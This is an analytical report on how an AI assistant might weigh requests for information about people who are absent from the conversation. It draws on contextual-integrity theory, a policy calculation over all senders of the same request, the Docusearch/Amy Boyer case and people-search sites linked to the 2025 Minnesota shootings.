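# When a harmless-looking request may target a particular person: how an AI assistant should treat people who are absent

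## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks. Many assistants can also search the web and combine what they find. People sometimes ask them about someone else, such as whether a landlord is honest, where a cousin now lives or who runs an online shop. This report calls the person asked about the absent person. Because absent people take no part in the conversation, they cannot correct an error, explain a change of address or object. Most people who ask have ordinary reasons, but a few are preparing to stalk or attack someone. An assistant that answers every such question will sometimes help those few, but refusing them all would fail a great many people who have done nothing wrong.

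People might send an AI assistant the request "Find out where [name] lives now" for different reasons. An old friend who has lost touch might want to write. A process server might need the address to deliver court papers to someone in a lawsuit. A survivor of domestic abuse might have heard that the man who hurt her has moved, and want to know whether he is now nearby. A stalker might want to go to the person's house.

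The four messages can be worded identically. Asking for a reason doesn't reliably tell them apart, since the stalker can tell the friend's story or the survivor's. The word "now" also fits all four. It suggests that the asker knew an earlier address and that the person has since moved, but people move for new jobs as well as to get away from someone.

### Three questions about one request

Arguments about requests like this often run together three questions that have separate answers.

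*Target inference* means concluding that a request is about a specific person. It is easy here because the request contains a name, but it can be much harder. Someone who asks when the staff of a small shop usually leave in the evening may be planning a delivery, or may be waiting for one employee. A request can also name someone without putting anyone at risk, such as a question about where a long-dead composer lived.

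*Intent inference* is concluding that the asker means to harm that person. The bare request for an address supports almost no such inference, because a stalker would write exactly the same request as the other three.

Whatever the asker intends, the effect that matters for the absent person is the answer's *added harm*, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what the asker could have done without it. Even a well-meaning asker can cause such harm. The old friend may post a photograph of the reunion, captioned with the name of the town, where somebody the person was hiding from will see it. A stalker who already has the address may do harm, but gains nothing when an assistant repeats it, so the answer adds none.

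*The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2011) sorts the vast majority of privacy harms into two categories. Subjective harm is the unwanted sense of being watched, with the anxiety or fear that comes with it. Objective harm occurs when somebody uses information about a person against that person, by coercion or in a way the person did not anticipate. A stalker who uses an address to reach somebody's front door does objective harm. Subjective harm can occur without a visit. For example, a woman who learns that somebody has been asking an AI assistant where she lives may start checking the street at night, even if the person asking was a school friend who wanted to send a birthday card.

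Mixing up the questions leads to two opposite mistakes. An assistant that assumes an asker is dangerous because the request is about a named person falls into *false suspicion*, the treatment of a legitimate asker as a likely wrongdoer. If it instead assumes an answer is harmless because the asker seems nice, it risks *facilitation*, help that someone then uses to harm another person. Always siding with the absent person would also be a mistake, because in the survivor's case that person is the abuser.

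### Lookup, aggregation and monitoring

A *lookup* asks for one fact about a person, such as an address. *Aggregation* combines facts from several sources into a profile that none of them gives alone. *Monitoring* is repeated or continuous observation of what a person does or where they are. These categories can overlap. If no single page contains an address, the assistant may have to combine details from a dozen pages to find it, so a request phrased as a lookup becomes aggregation, and a lookup repeated every month becomes monitoring.

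These kinds of task matter because checking each fact separately will miss what the facts reveal together. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions that the first person whose confession he ever heard admitted to a murder. Later, at a party, a man greets the priest warmly and remarks that he was the first person to confess to him. A guest who has heard both remarks knows that the man is a murderer, though neither remark reveals this on its own.

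Nissenbaum, a privacy theorist at Cornell Tech, argues that the moral standing of a whole does not derive from its parts. Her example is a fertiliser bomb, which nobody would defend on the grounds that its ingredients are benign when people buy them separately. Similarly, every fact in a woman's profile can be public and dull, yet a violent man can learn from the profile where she will be alone on Thursday evening. Aggregation also bears on target inference, because a handful of details about an unnamed person can be enough to identify them.

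Monitoring gathers information about a person over time. Nissenbaum compares ten people who each glance into a shopper's cart on a different day with one party that records the contents on all ten days. The ten people together see the same groceries, but only the one keeping records can find a pattern. Moving house is one of the few defences open to someone in danger because it makes a known address out of date, and monitoring takes that defence away by tracking where the person goes.

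### Contextual integrity

Passing on someone's address can be wrong even when dozens of people already know it, including neighbours, friends, the employer, the dentist and whoever delivers the post. If privacy meant secrecy, there would be no privacy left to protect, so we need a different idea of privacy to explain why sharing the address can be wrong.

The theory of *contextual integrity* answers this. Nissenbaum proposed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, which the prominent theories of the time did not explain satisfactorily. She argued that each social setting has its own norms for gathering and distributing information, and that a practice violates privacy when it breaks them. Her book *Privacy in Context* (2009) developed the argument in full. Extracts kept by Internet2, a networking consortium of American universities,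 include the book's definition of an informational norm. It is a rule for the flow of information with five parameters: the subject of the information, the sender and the recipient (each acting in a certain role), the type of information, and the terms on which it flows, which Nissenbaum calls the *transmission principle*. On this view, information can move without violating privacy as long as it moves appropriately.

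Suppose a postal worker knows a woman's new address from delivering her letters and tells her former partner when he asks for it. The table shows the flow of information when the post arrives, when the postal worker tells the former partner, and when an assistant answers the opening request.

| Parameter | Delivering the post | Telling the ex-partner | An assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | the resident | the resident | the resident |
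| Information type | home address | home address | home address |
| Sender | the resident, or people who write to her | the postal worker | the assistant, from pages it found |
| Recipient | a postal worker, on the job | a former partner | an asker in an unknown role |
| Transmission principle | for delivering mail, in confidence | as a favour, without her knowledge | unstated |

The sender, the recipient and the transmission principle all change between delivering the post and telling the ex-partner, so nothing that made the original flow acceptable still holds. The subject and the information type stay the same, which is why judging only by how sensitive the information is would miss the difference. The same comparison answers the defence that the address was public anyway. In the book's phrase, "public" is not synonymous with "up for grabs". Nissenbaum's own example is court records. A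 paper file that a visitor must ask for at a courthouse contains the same words as the same file on the open web, but comparing the five parameters carefully shows how much has changed between them.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five, but the most useful for the opening request. The extracts at Internet2 list several such principles, including confidentiality, consent, reciprocity, entitlement and need. Of the four senders, the process server can cite an entitlement from the court case, the survivor can cite need, and the old friend relies on reciprocity or on a guess that the absent person would consent. The stalker has no such justification and will falsely claim one of the others.

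"Find out where [name] lives now" specifies two parameters, the subject and the information type, but omits the recipient's role and the terms. Nissenbaum reports that two large survey studies she ran with Kirsten Martin found that people care about all five parameters, and that descriptions with gaps are ambiguous, so people interpret them differently. An assistant given this request has to fill in the gaps, as those respondents did. It can imagine the friend and approve, or imagine the stalker and disapprove, but either way it is judging a flow that it has partly made up.

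The theory may also be missing a parameter. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum on formal versions of it, urged her to add the recipient's *use* of the information, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". The case for adding it looks strong here, because two former classmates with the same role and the same claim to an address may differ only in what they will do when they arrive.

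#### The objection from existing norms

If a flow is suspect because it breaks an established norm, then the theory favours whatever norms already exist. Nissenbaum raised this objection herself and conceded in the book that the theory in its first form is "inherently conservative". *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (van de Poel, 2022) gives two reasons to worry about this conservatism. Norms can survive because they serve the powerful, and some moral problems are too new for the old norms to help.

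Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, develops the harder version, in which no settled norm exists. The evaluator then borrows a norm from a similar setting, and the choice of setting decides the result. Nissenbaum compared web search with a library and concluded that search companies should keep people's queries strictly confidential, as librarians do. Prégent replies that the Yellow Pages, newspapers and television news are also public stores of information, and that their norm is open access. Had Nissenbaum used one of those as the model, the companies' tracking of searches would not have stood out as a problem.

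The Yellow Pages comparison is even more of a problem when the question is about a person's address. Treating an assistant as either a telephone directory or a library leaves out the absent person's interests. A directory exists to give out addresses, and a library's confidentiality protects the asker's search history but not the woman whose address he is looking for.

Nissenbaum replies that existing norms get only a presumption in their favour. A practice that breaks one is a *prima facie* violation, which means that it looks like a violation at first but can still turn out to be legitimate. To decide, Nissenbaum compares how the old and new practices affect the interests of everyone involved, how they affect ethical and political values such as autonomy and fairness, and how well they serve the purposes of the setting. She puts most weight on these purposes because other theories tend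 to leave them out. In medicine, for example, patients who fear that their records will reach employers may lie to their doctors or stay away, and then doctors can't treat them properly. The purpose of medicine can also count against the patient, as when doctors report certain infectious diseases to health officials because stopping contagion is part of that purpose.

The same reasoning explains why postal workers should keep addresses confidential. If people expected carriers to hand out addresses, those with something to fear would stop giving their real ones, and their mail would stop reaching them. The norm of confidentiality passes the test because the postal service needs it.

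Critics don't think the reply helps much in general. Prégent points out that people disagree about purposes as much as about norms. One observer sees American health care as a system for relieving suffering, and another sees a market whose dominant values are speed and efficiency. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, adds that the theory doesn't rank the values an evaluator must weigh, so a conscientious judge could defend opposite rulings on the same facts. Nissenbaum grants that it may sometimes be impossible to find a relevant norm. She argues that rival theories do no better, and that mapping an information flow and asking whom and what it serves can be enough even without an older practice for comparison.

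Both sides seem to be right about different cases. Hardly anyone disputes what a postal service is for, so the appeal to purpose works there. People still disagree about what a general-purpose assistant is for and whom it serves besides the person typing. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) ran into the same limit when they built a system to control which clinic staff can retrieve which documents. In *Privacy Conductor*, they note that contextual integrity evaluates a flow of information against a norm but does not determine the norm. They had an accountable authority write the rules in advance and assumed that another system had already confirmed each requester's role. An assistant open to the public usually has neither rules that specific nor any way to confirm who is asking.

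### Counting over everyone who asks

The assistant has to respond somehow. One way to choose is to stop asking who this particular sender is, and to think of the response as a policy for everyone who sends the same words in the same circumstances. (Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, recommends a version of this exercise with 1,000 imaginary users.)

Let *p* be the share of senders who mean harm, *B* the average benefit of an answer to a legitimate sender, and *H* the average added harm from an answer to a harmful one. Declining counts as zero. Then answering beats declining when

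(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*,

which rearranges to *B* > *p*(*B* + *H*), and so to

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

The right-hand side is a threshold. When the possible harm to the absent person is large compared with the benefit, a very small share of harmful senders is enough to make answering the worse policy.

Suppose that 1,000 people send the request, 5 of them mean harm, and an answer is worth 1 unit to each of the other 995. If *H* is 500, answering everyone does 995 units of good and 5 × 500 = 2,500 units of harm. The threshold is 1/501, or about 2 harmful senders in 1,000, so 5 is too many. If *H* is only 50, answering the same 1,000 people does 995 units of good and 250 units of harm, and the threshold rises to nearly 20 in 1,000.

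*H* is added harm, and *B* should be added benefit for the same reason. If anyone could find an address in a minute, an assistant that provides it adds less harm, but also less benefit, since the old friend could have found it just as quickly. If both shrink by the same factor, the threshold does not move. Availability favours answering only if it reduces the harm by a larger factor than the benefit.

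#### A response between answering and declining

An assistant can also offer to help pass on a message, for example by helping the asker write a letter and suggesting a relative or former colleague who could forward it. The absent person then decides whether to reply. In the terms of contextual integrity, the offer makes consent the transmission principle, which was blank before. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this keeps 80% of the benefit of an answer and allows 5% of the harm.

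| Response to all 1,000 senders | Benefit | Harm if *H* = 50 | Net | Harm if *H* = 500 | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the address | 995 | 250 | 745 | 2,500 | −1,505 |
| Help pass on a message | 796 | 12.5 | 783.5 | 125 | 671 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When *H* is 500, the message is much the best of the three options. Surprisingly, it is also the best when *H* is 50, even though giving the address already looked fine at that value. On these figures, the message is best whenever *H* is between about 42 and 3,200. Giving the address is best below that range, and declining is best above it. Because the range is so wide, an assistant that can only answer or refuse will probably often be choosing between the second-best option and the worst.

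The 80% is an average over people with quite different needs. A message suits the old friend almost perfectly. It does little for the process server, who has to deliver papers whether or not the recipient wants to reply. It could harm the survivor, who wants above all to avoid contacting the man and would get better help from a victims' advocate.

Some halfway responses also fail. If the assistant names the town but withholds the street, the asker can keep asking. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Say Something Else*, in which assistants draft messages while protecting the user's own secrets. When the assistants replaced private details with vaguer ones, two rounds of ordinary follow-up questions raised the rate at which an adversary guessed the exact secret by 11.8 percentage points on average. A vague reply narrows the possibilities and also reveals that there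 is something to find. Forwarding a letter has the advantage of giving the asker no part of the address.

#### The cost of insult

Declining also does some harm, which the comparison so far has left out. A refusal that implies the asker might be a stalker is unpleasant for the 995 who aren't, and some philosophers hold that unfounded suspicion wrongs a person even if it never shows. Let *S* be the harm to each legitimate asker. Answering is then better than declining when (1 − *p*)(*B* + *S*) > *pH*.

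With *S* at 0.2, the insult from declining 1,000 requests adds up to a loss of 199 units, and the threshold at *H* = 500 rises only slightly, from about 2.0 harmful senders in 1,000 to about 2.4. The result would reverse only if the insult harmed each asker by about one and a half times what the address was worth to them. The insult matters more where the stakes are lower, and an assistant can easily reduce *S* by making the same offer to everybody and leaving out the accusation.

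#### No verdict on the asker

This calculation doesn't require the assistant to decide that the user is dangerous, just as a pharmacist can keep certain medicines behind the counter without accusing any customer. When the assistant withholds the address in the *H* = 500 case, the chance that this user is harmless is still 99.5%, and it can say so.

Evidence about the individual still matters because it changes which group the sender belongs to. Suppose the sender adds, "she has blocked me everywhere", and 50 of every 1,000 people who write that sentence mean harm. Now *p* is 5%, which is above the 2% threshold for *H* = 50. Giving the address is therefore the wrong policy even at the lower stakes, although 950 of the 1,000 are innocent. Offering a message is also no longer a good alternative, because she has refused contact.

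Accuracy is a poor substitute for this kind of counting, because when harmful cases are rare, a system can be right nearly all the time and still get most of the harmful ones wrong. Thornton and colleagues tested language models on 214 disclosures from court cases under HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, which prohibited 20 of them. The most accurate configuration got 87.8% of the cases right but permitted 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures. A program that permitted every disclosure would have scored about 91%.

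#### What the numbers rest on

Every figure in the worked example is made up, and nobody has measured the real ones well. Estimating *p* would require finding out what people did after they received an address, which harmful senders have reason to hide. *H* depends on what a stalker would have managed without the answer. *B* is an average, and a few people can dominate it. Suppose 50 of the 995 legitimate senders are survivors for whom the address is worth 40 units, because it tells them whether they are safe at home. The benefit of answering is then 945 + 2,000 = 2,945, which exceeds the 2,500 units of harm in the *H* = 500 case, so answering now beats declining.

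The offer of a message is less sensitive to *H*, but it depends heavily on the guess that only 5% of the harm gets through. That share will be higher if a forwarded letter frightens the recipient or the asker can trick the go-between into revealing the address. At *H* = 500, with the original benefits, the offer becomes worse than declining once about 32% of the harm gets through.

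## The Docusearch case: a broker that sold a woman's details to her killer

On 15 October 1999 Liam Youens shot and killed Amy Boyer, a 20-year-old woman who had been at high school with him, as she left her workplace in New Hampshire. He then killed himself. Five weeks earlier he had bought her work address from Docusearch, an internet business that looked people up for a fee. Docusearch was a *data broker*, a company that collects and sells information about people it has no direct dealings with. Boyer's mother, Helen Remsburg, sued the company and the people behind it. The court papers show what Docusearch knew about Youens at each order.

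### Five orders in six weeks

This table comes from the *Order of Certification* (2002) of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. Neither side disputed the facts in the order.

| Date in 1999 | What Youens sent | What Docusearch did |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | An order for Boyer's date of birth, $20 | Telephoned him that day, then sent the birth dates of several other Amy Boyers |
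| 30 July | Boyer's home address, to improve the search, and an order for her Social Security number, $45 | Supplied the number on 2 August |
| 3 August | An order for her employment details, $109 | Made a call of under a minute on 6 August, failed to find the details and later refunded him |
| 20 August | A second order for her employment details, $109 | Supplied her workplace on 8 September |
| 6 September | An order to locate her by her Social Security number, $30 | Supplied her home address on 7 September |

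The first order named Boyer, so it was easy to tell who the target was, but wanting someone's date of birth is almost no evidence of intent. In an email the next day, Youens offered Boyer's home address. This revealed a little more, because it meant he wasn't an old friend who had lost touch with her. A friend who had the address could have written to her.

There were fewer innocent explanations for ordering her Social Security number (which American lenders and public offices use to identify people) and the name of her employer. The most likely was a debt, because a creditor who has won in court may want to collect from the debtor's wages. But a lender would normally have her date of birth and Social Security number from the loan application, and Youens was trying to buy them. A real creditor could also have said what the debt was.

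The last order is the oddest, because Youens paid $30 for a home address although he had given Docusearch one for the same woman in July. He may have been checking that she still lived there, which a process server might also do. But his second order for her workplace was still open, so he was about to know both where she lived and where she worked.

Some invented figures illustrate how much a broker could learn from the sequence of orders. Suppose 5 of every 1,000 clients who order a date of birth mean harm. Suppose 40% of those five, but only 5% of the other 995, go on to order the workplace of someone whose home address they already have. That leaves 2 harmful clients and about 50 harmless ones. If half of the harmful clients and a tenth of the harmless ones then pay for the address they supplied themselves, 1 harmful client remains among about 6. Five in six are still innocent, so an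 accusation would usually be wrong. But the risk has risen from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 6, and Docusearch could have seen the change using only its own order history. The agreed facts contain no sign that anyone there read the orders together.

### What one question would have cost

Kenneth Zeiss, one of Docusearch's two owners, telephoned Youens on the day of the first order. Zeiss could not remember why he called, but guessed that it was to verify the order. Asking Youens what the information was for would have added perhaps a minute to the call.

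American courts often judge a precaution by a formula from Judge Learned Hand. Volokh's *Tort Law vs. Privacy* (2014) explains that, under this formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability that it would prevent the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If asking a question costs $5 in staff time and the loss of a life is valued, for the arithmetic only, at $10 million, asking is worthwhile when it prevents one killing in every two million orders.

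Youens could have lied. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research group in Washington, supported Remsburg in court. According to its *Amicus Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2002), which relies here on her lawyers' papers, both owners tried to check that clients had lawful purposes, but only by asking for a verbal assurance. They named "jealous ex-boyfriends" among the clients they hoped to avoid. Such an assurance is worth little on the first order, but it would have been worth more by the fifth, when Youens would have needed a single story to account for the Social Security number, the workplace and an address he already had.

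Docusearch could also have asked Boyer for her consent. To find her workplace, it used a subcontractor, Michele Gambino, who phoned Boyer and made a *pretext call*, in which the caller lies about their identity or purpose. Gambino lied to Boyer about both. An honest caller could have told Boyer during the same call that Liam Youens wanted to know where she worked, and she could have refused to say.

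### What the police found afterwards

After the killing, police found guns and ammunition in Youens's bedroom. They also found a website where he had written about stalking and killing Boyer. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire noted that the defendants knew none of this when Docusearch filled the orders, and that the record did not show whether a search engine would have led them to the site.

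Douglas (2005), in *Testimony of Robert Douglas*, told a Senate committee that typing Boyer's name into any free search engine would have been enough. Douglas had been an expert witness for her family, and no court tested the claim. He also testified that, days before the call to Boyer, another Docusearch caller had tried to trick a mother in Texas into revealing her daughter's address, and that the mother replied that her daughter had a restraining order against the client. If this is right, the company had recently been warned about the kind of client it attracted, though not about Youens.

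### Why the court found a duty

The federal judge asked the New Hampshire Supreme Court to settle five questions of state law before he went further. Dalianis (2003) wrote the court's answers in *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc*. The first question was whether an investigator or broker who sells information about someone owes that person any duty.

New Hampshire's general rule favored Docusearch, because private citizens have no general duty to protect others from a third party's crimes. It would be unfair to hold people responsible for crimes they had no reason to expect, and they may ordinarily assume that others will obey the law. One exception depends on a special relationship, such as a therapist's duty to protect an identified victim. The court used another, for special circumstances, which applies when a defendant's own conduct creates "an especial temptation and opportunity for criminal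 misconduct". A broker who sells a stalker an address helps create the opportunity for a crime, unlike someone who merely fails to stop a burglar.

The crime still had to be foreseeable, but this did not require Docusearch to have predicted the murder or recognised Youens as dangerous. Dalianis wrote that neither the exact occurrence nor the precise injuries need be foreseeable. The court considered the risks of investigators selling personal information and identified two, stalking and identity theft. Nobody disputed that stalkers sometimes use investigators to find their victims, and the court cited an estimate that stalkers pursue about a million women and 371,000 men in the United States each year.

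That estimate counts victims. It doesn't show what share of a broker's clients are stalkers, which is the *p* of the earlier calculation, and the court did not try to work it out. The conclusion probably still holds, because the possible harm is a killing and the precaution is only a phone call. The duty is also modest, since a broker may still sell personal information if it takes reasonable care in disclosing it.

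The court added that this was "especially true" when the investigator knows neither the client nor the client's purpose. Docusearch had argued nearly the opposite, that it would owe a duty only if it knew a sale would increase the risk of a violent attack, the Associated Press reported in March 2004.

The court gave the point one sentence, but the reasoning is easy to supply. A broker who knows a client well may have grounds for ruling out that the client is a stalker, but one who knows nothing must treat the client as a random draw from everyone who places that order. If ignorance were a defence, the safest policy for a broker would be never to ask. Kadri (2024), in *Brokered Abuse*, finds this incentive in a Californian law that forbids anyone to post a registered stalking victim's address online with intent to threaten the victim or incite violence. A broker that asks no questions can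 easily comply with that law.

### Five answers, and one workplace

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does a broker owe a duty to the person whose information it sells? | Yes, reasonable care |
| Can that person sue for intrusion upon seclusion over a Social Security number taken from a credit agency? | Yes, if she proves that an ordinary person would find the intrusion offensive |
| Can she sue for intrusion over a work address obtained by a pretext call? | No, if the public can readily observe where she works |
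| Can she sue for commercial appropriation of her identity? | No, because the broker profits from the information and not from her reputation |
| Can someone deceived by a pretext call sue under the state's consumer protection law? | Yes, even though she bought nothing |

The court's first and third answers treat Boyer's workplace address differently. The third concerns intrusion upon seclusion, a privacy tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages) that protects only what is secret, secluded or private. The court reasoned that most people work in public places and travel there in plain view, so Gambino's lie could not make the address a private fact. Under the first answer, a broker must still take care before selling that address to a stranger.

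The two answers are consistent because the tort depends on the type of information, while the duty of care depends on what a recipient might do with it. Information that the tort doesn't protect as private can therefore still be dangerous to hand over. What a recipient might do with information is close to the parameter that Datta urged Nissenbaum to add to contextual integrity.

There is also some reason to doubt that the workplace was so easy to observe. Docusearch failed to find it at the first attempt, and used deceit to get it 36 days after the first order. Boyer had kept her name out of a household directory, according to EPIC. Someone looking for her could watch her arrive at the office only if they knew where she worked. Sherman (2023), in *People Search Data Brokers, Stalking, and ‘Publicly Available Information’ Carve-Outs*, makes a similar argument about the public records behind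 today's people-search sites. Gathering them into a searchable profile changes the risk, he argues, and customers are paying for that work.

### Did the sale make a difference?

In *Can the Internet Kill?*, Sweet (2003) doubted that the sale caused the death. Youens knew where Boyer lived, so he could have followed her to work one morning or attacked her at home. In this report's terms, Sweet thought the added harm was small.

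Sweet may be right, but Youens's conduct suggests otherwise. Youens ordered Boyer's work address twice and waited more than a month for it. Douglas testified that Youens had decided to ambush Boyer as she left work but didn't know where she worked. Sweet also thought Boyer's Social Security number was irrelevant to the killing, but Douglas said that Docusearch gave it to Gambino and that it helped her sound official. If so, Youens's purchase of the number helped Docusearch get the work address.

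Docusearch agreed in March 2004 to pay Remsburg $85,000, and the case ended without a trial. The state court had held that a duty exists, but left open whether Docusearch had breached it and whether a breach caused the death. Sweet and Sherman both overstate this decision. Sweet wrote that the court had found Docusearch liable, and Sherman wrote that it had ruled that the company violated its duty.

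The ruling binds only New Hampshire's courts, but EPIC's *Amicus Brief* cited it in *Gordon v. Softech*, a federal case about the resale of drivers' records, which federal law allows only for listed purposes. In 2013, the appeals court held that resellers must use reasonable care when they answer requests. This duty is similar to the one in New Hampshire, but the court based it on the federal statute.

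### Volokh's objection

Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, argues that duties of care can themselves damage privacy. A firm that may have to pay for a stranger's crime has a reason to find out more about everyone it deals with. Volokh describes this as pressure to "investigate, surveil, disclose", and it grows as checking gets cheaper. Courts once excused employers from nationwide background checks because these were expensive and unreliable. Now that the checks are quick and cheap, failing to run one can count as negligence. Volokh cites a survey with a self-selected sample in which 73% of employers ran criminal checks on every job candidate. Of those asked why, 55% said that one reason was to reduce their liability for negligent hiring.

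The objection is reasonable when applied to brokers. Sweet expected the ruling to make them research and screen their clients more thoroughly. A careful broker might require the survivor from the opening example to describe the abuse and prove who she is. The broker would then have a file on her that it could lose or that the police could demand.

Docusearch, however, could have taken several precautions without learning anything new about the client. It already had his name, his address, two phone numbers and a record of his orders. It could have read that record, searched for Boyer's name or declined to sell her workplace. A duty of care pushes a firm to collect more information about its clients only if the firm insists on making the sale. The firm can also meet that duty by selling less, though this would make its service less useful to honest clients.

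Remsburg's lawyer, David Gottesman, argued that Docusearch should have told Boyer about the request and made sure that Youens had a legitimate reason. Both precautions affect the asker's privacy. Notice might have saved Boyer, but in the survivor's case, her abuser would learn that she was looking for him. Volokh's point therefore holds for notice and for purpose checks applied to everybody, but it is much weaker against a broker that only withholds the riskiest item. Volokh grants that safety may sometimes outweigh privacy, and tentatively prefers that legislatures decide when.

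### From a broker to an assistant

An AI assistant usually knows even less about its user than Docusearch knew about Youens, who had given a name and paid by card. If a broker should take more care when it doesn't know its client, so should an assistant. An assistant with web search may also answer in seconds at no extra charge, while Youens spent $204 after the refund and waited almost six weeks.

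Other parts of the case apply less well to an AI assistant. The ruling concerns investigators and brokers who sell information to clients, and one of Docusearch's owners held a private investigator's licence. It is unclear whether a court would treat an assistant's developer the same way. An assistant that only reads public pages also deceives nobody, so the court's answer about pretext calls would not apply. Such an assistant will often add less harm, too, since Gambino obtained something that Docusearch had failed to find without her.

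Zeiss could telephone his client. An assistant can easily ask the same question in the conversation, but it usually has no customer file to check the answer against. If it keeps no memory between conversations, and a user spreads five requests over six weeks, each one looks like a first, unremarkable question. Keeping a memory would let the assistant see the sequence, but it would require storing a history of every user's interest in other people, which is the kind of record Volokh warns about.

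## People-search sites and the 2025 Minnesota shootings

In the early hours of 14 June 2025, Vance Boelter, disguised as a police officer, drove to the homes of four Minnesota lawmakers. He killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the state House, and her husband, and wounded Senator John Hoffman and Hoffman's wife. In his abandoned car, police found notebooks with a handwritten list of 11 *people-search sites*, which are data brokers that show or sell profiles of named people to the public. Docusearch had to telephone Amy Boyer and lie to find out where she worked, but these sites supply information from a database, usually within minutes.

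### What the notebooks establish

The notebooks also held the names of more than 45 state and federal officials, with Hortman's home address beside her name. The Record's *Minnesota lawmaker's alleged killer had list of data broker websites in car* (2025) reports, citing the FBI's affidavit, that Boelter had noted which sites were free and how much information a user had to enter. Uren's *Data Brokers Are a Killer's Best Friend* (2025) quotes another passage, in which the FBI alleged that he had listed the home addresses of many officials, "mostly or all Democrats".

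It is unclear where Boelter got the addresses. The Legislature's website had posted members' addresses for years and removed them only after the shootings, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *How did shooter find Minnesota lawmakers' homes?* (2025). Uren cites a New York Times report that Hortman's address was on her campaign website and Hoffman's on his official page. Dodds, in *How mainstream online tools are exposing Americans to organized crime*, notes that the affidavit does not establish whether Boelter used people-search sites.

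Some accounts go further than this evidence allows. EPIC's *Data Broker Harms to Public Officials* describes the court documents as showing that he found the addresses through people-search sites. Adler, Kadri and Sharma (2025), in *Brokered Violence*, write that he amassed dossiers from these sites for less than the price of a tank of gas. Either may turn out to be true, since people who compare the prices of services usually plan to use them. But a list of sites is evidence of planning and doesn't show which source supplied which address.

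In June 2026 Boelter pleaded guilty to all the federal counts, including stalking and murder, but his plea did not settle which websites he used. *Boelter Pleaded Guilty for His Role in the Stalking and Murder* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota) mentions GPS navigation and the internet but no particular website. He admitted spending months identifying and stalking his targets, and on 23 July a judge sentenced him to two life terms plus 40 years (Schmidt and Lauer, *Man who killed Minnesota lawmaker sentenced to life*, 2026). In the separate state case he is still only accused. He pleaded not guilty (MPR News, *Judge sets Nov. 2 state trial date for Hortman assassin*, 2026), and the new trial date is 10 May 2027 (MPR News, *Vance Boelter's state murder trial delayed until next year*, 2026).

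### From scattered records to a profile

Much of the information that people-search sites sell comes from government records. Sherman lists voter rolls, property filings, marriage certificates, court documents and professional licences among the sources. Businesses also supply data. Signing up for an app, joining a rewards programme or ordering a pizza can produce data for sale, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *What are 'people search' websites* (2025).

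The site then matches entries that belong to the same person. A deed gives a name and an address, and a marriage certificate gives two names. Once the site has linked the two records, a search for a woman can return the address of a house whose deed names only her husband.

The links also make it hard for people to protect themselves. Dodds interviewed "Julia" (an alias), whose partner had a stalker. Julia barely used social media, but the stalker found the phone number of her family's home and threatened her relatives. When Julia paid a small fee to search for herself, she found her past addresses and the names of her roommates and closest friends. Deleting all her own accounts would not have removed the records about her parents.

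People-search companies also keep their profiles up to date. Sherman describes a journalist, Mara Hvistendahl, who had her listings removed and then found that the companies had built new ones from fresh voter, licence and postal records. An abuser can therefore keep monitoring someone just by repeating an old search.

The table compares a people-search site with the older way of finding a record.

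| | Visiting a records office | Searching a site |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | travel, time and perhaps a copying fee | sometimes nothing, or as little as $0.95 a record |
| Distance | wherever the office is | none |
| Speed | office hours, and longer if there are several offices | minutes, at any hour |
| What the searcher must already know | which office to try | often just a name |
| Who sees the request | an official, who may want identification or a reason | usually nobody who checks |

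Few people read public files when they had to make a trip to see them, though anyone could. Lawyers call the protection this gave people *practical obscurity*. Sherman notes that in Washington, D.C., someone requesting criminal records from the police typically has to fill out a form and may have to show identification. Even buying information from a broker once took some patience, as Youens found.

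Obscurity is more likely to stop people who are less persistent, and persistence is only loosely related to intent. A man who is furious at midnight cannot visit a county office until morning, and by then he may have calmed down. An old friend may also decide that the trip isn't worth it. Someone who plans for months, as Boelter did, would probably make the trip. Don Gemberling, of a Minnesota group that campaigns for open records, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that "serious ideologues" will do whatever they must to find somebody. He is probably right about them, but many people who frighten or attack a former partner don't plan so elaborately.

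### "It is public anyway"

Suppliers of personal information often defend themselves by saying that it is public anyway, so providing it adds almost no harm. The more work their answer saves the searcher, the weaker this defence is.

If somebody had asked an AI assistant for Hortman's home address before the shootings, and it had repeated the one on her campaign website, the answer would have added almost nothing, because the asker could have found the page in a minute. Publishing the address also served a purpose. Senator Ron Latz told The Minnesota Star Tribune that residents value knowing their legislators live nearby.

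Now suppose that a woman has moved to escape a former partner, and that her new address appears in one court filing in a county he has never connected with her. The filing is public too, but to find it he would have to know which county to search. An assistant that gives him the address spares him that step, and so adds nearly all of the resulting harm.

A request for a list like Boelter's falls between these two. Each legislator's address might be on a public page, but a single list of the homes of 45 officials from one party, with the names of their relatives, saves days of work. Few honest people need such a list. A constituent wants to reach one or two legislators, and a campaigner writing to all of them can use their office addresses, which an assistant can give to anyone.

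The defence that addresses are available elsewhere gets weaker when every supplier uses it. Gemberling argued that taking addresses off government websites "wouldn't change a thing", because people would go to the private sector instead. Sherman writes that many brokers treat their product as no different from the government records it comes from. If both arguments are right, neither supplier adds any harm, even though together they make all of it possible.

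A hypothetical example shows what has gone wrong. Ten sites hold the same address, and nobody else has it. The 100 people who look for it intend harm and try the sites in random order. Sixty would give up after one site, 30 after three, and 10 would try all ten.

| Sites that refuse | Searchers who fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 5 | about 33 |
| 9 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 |

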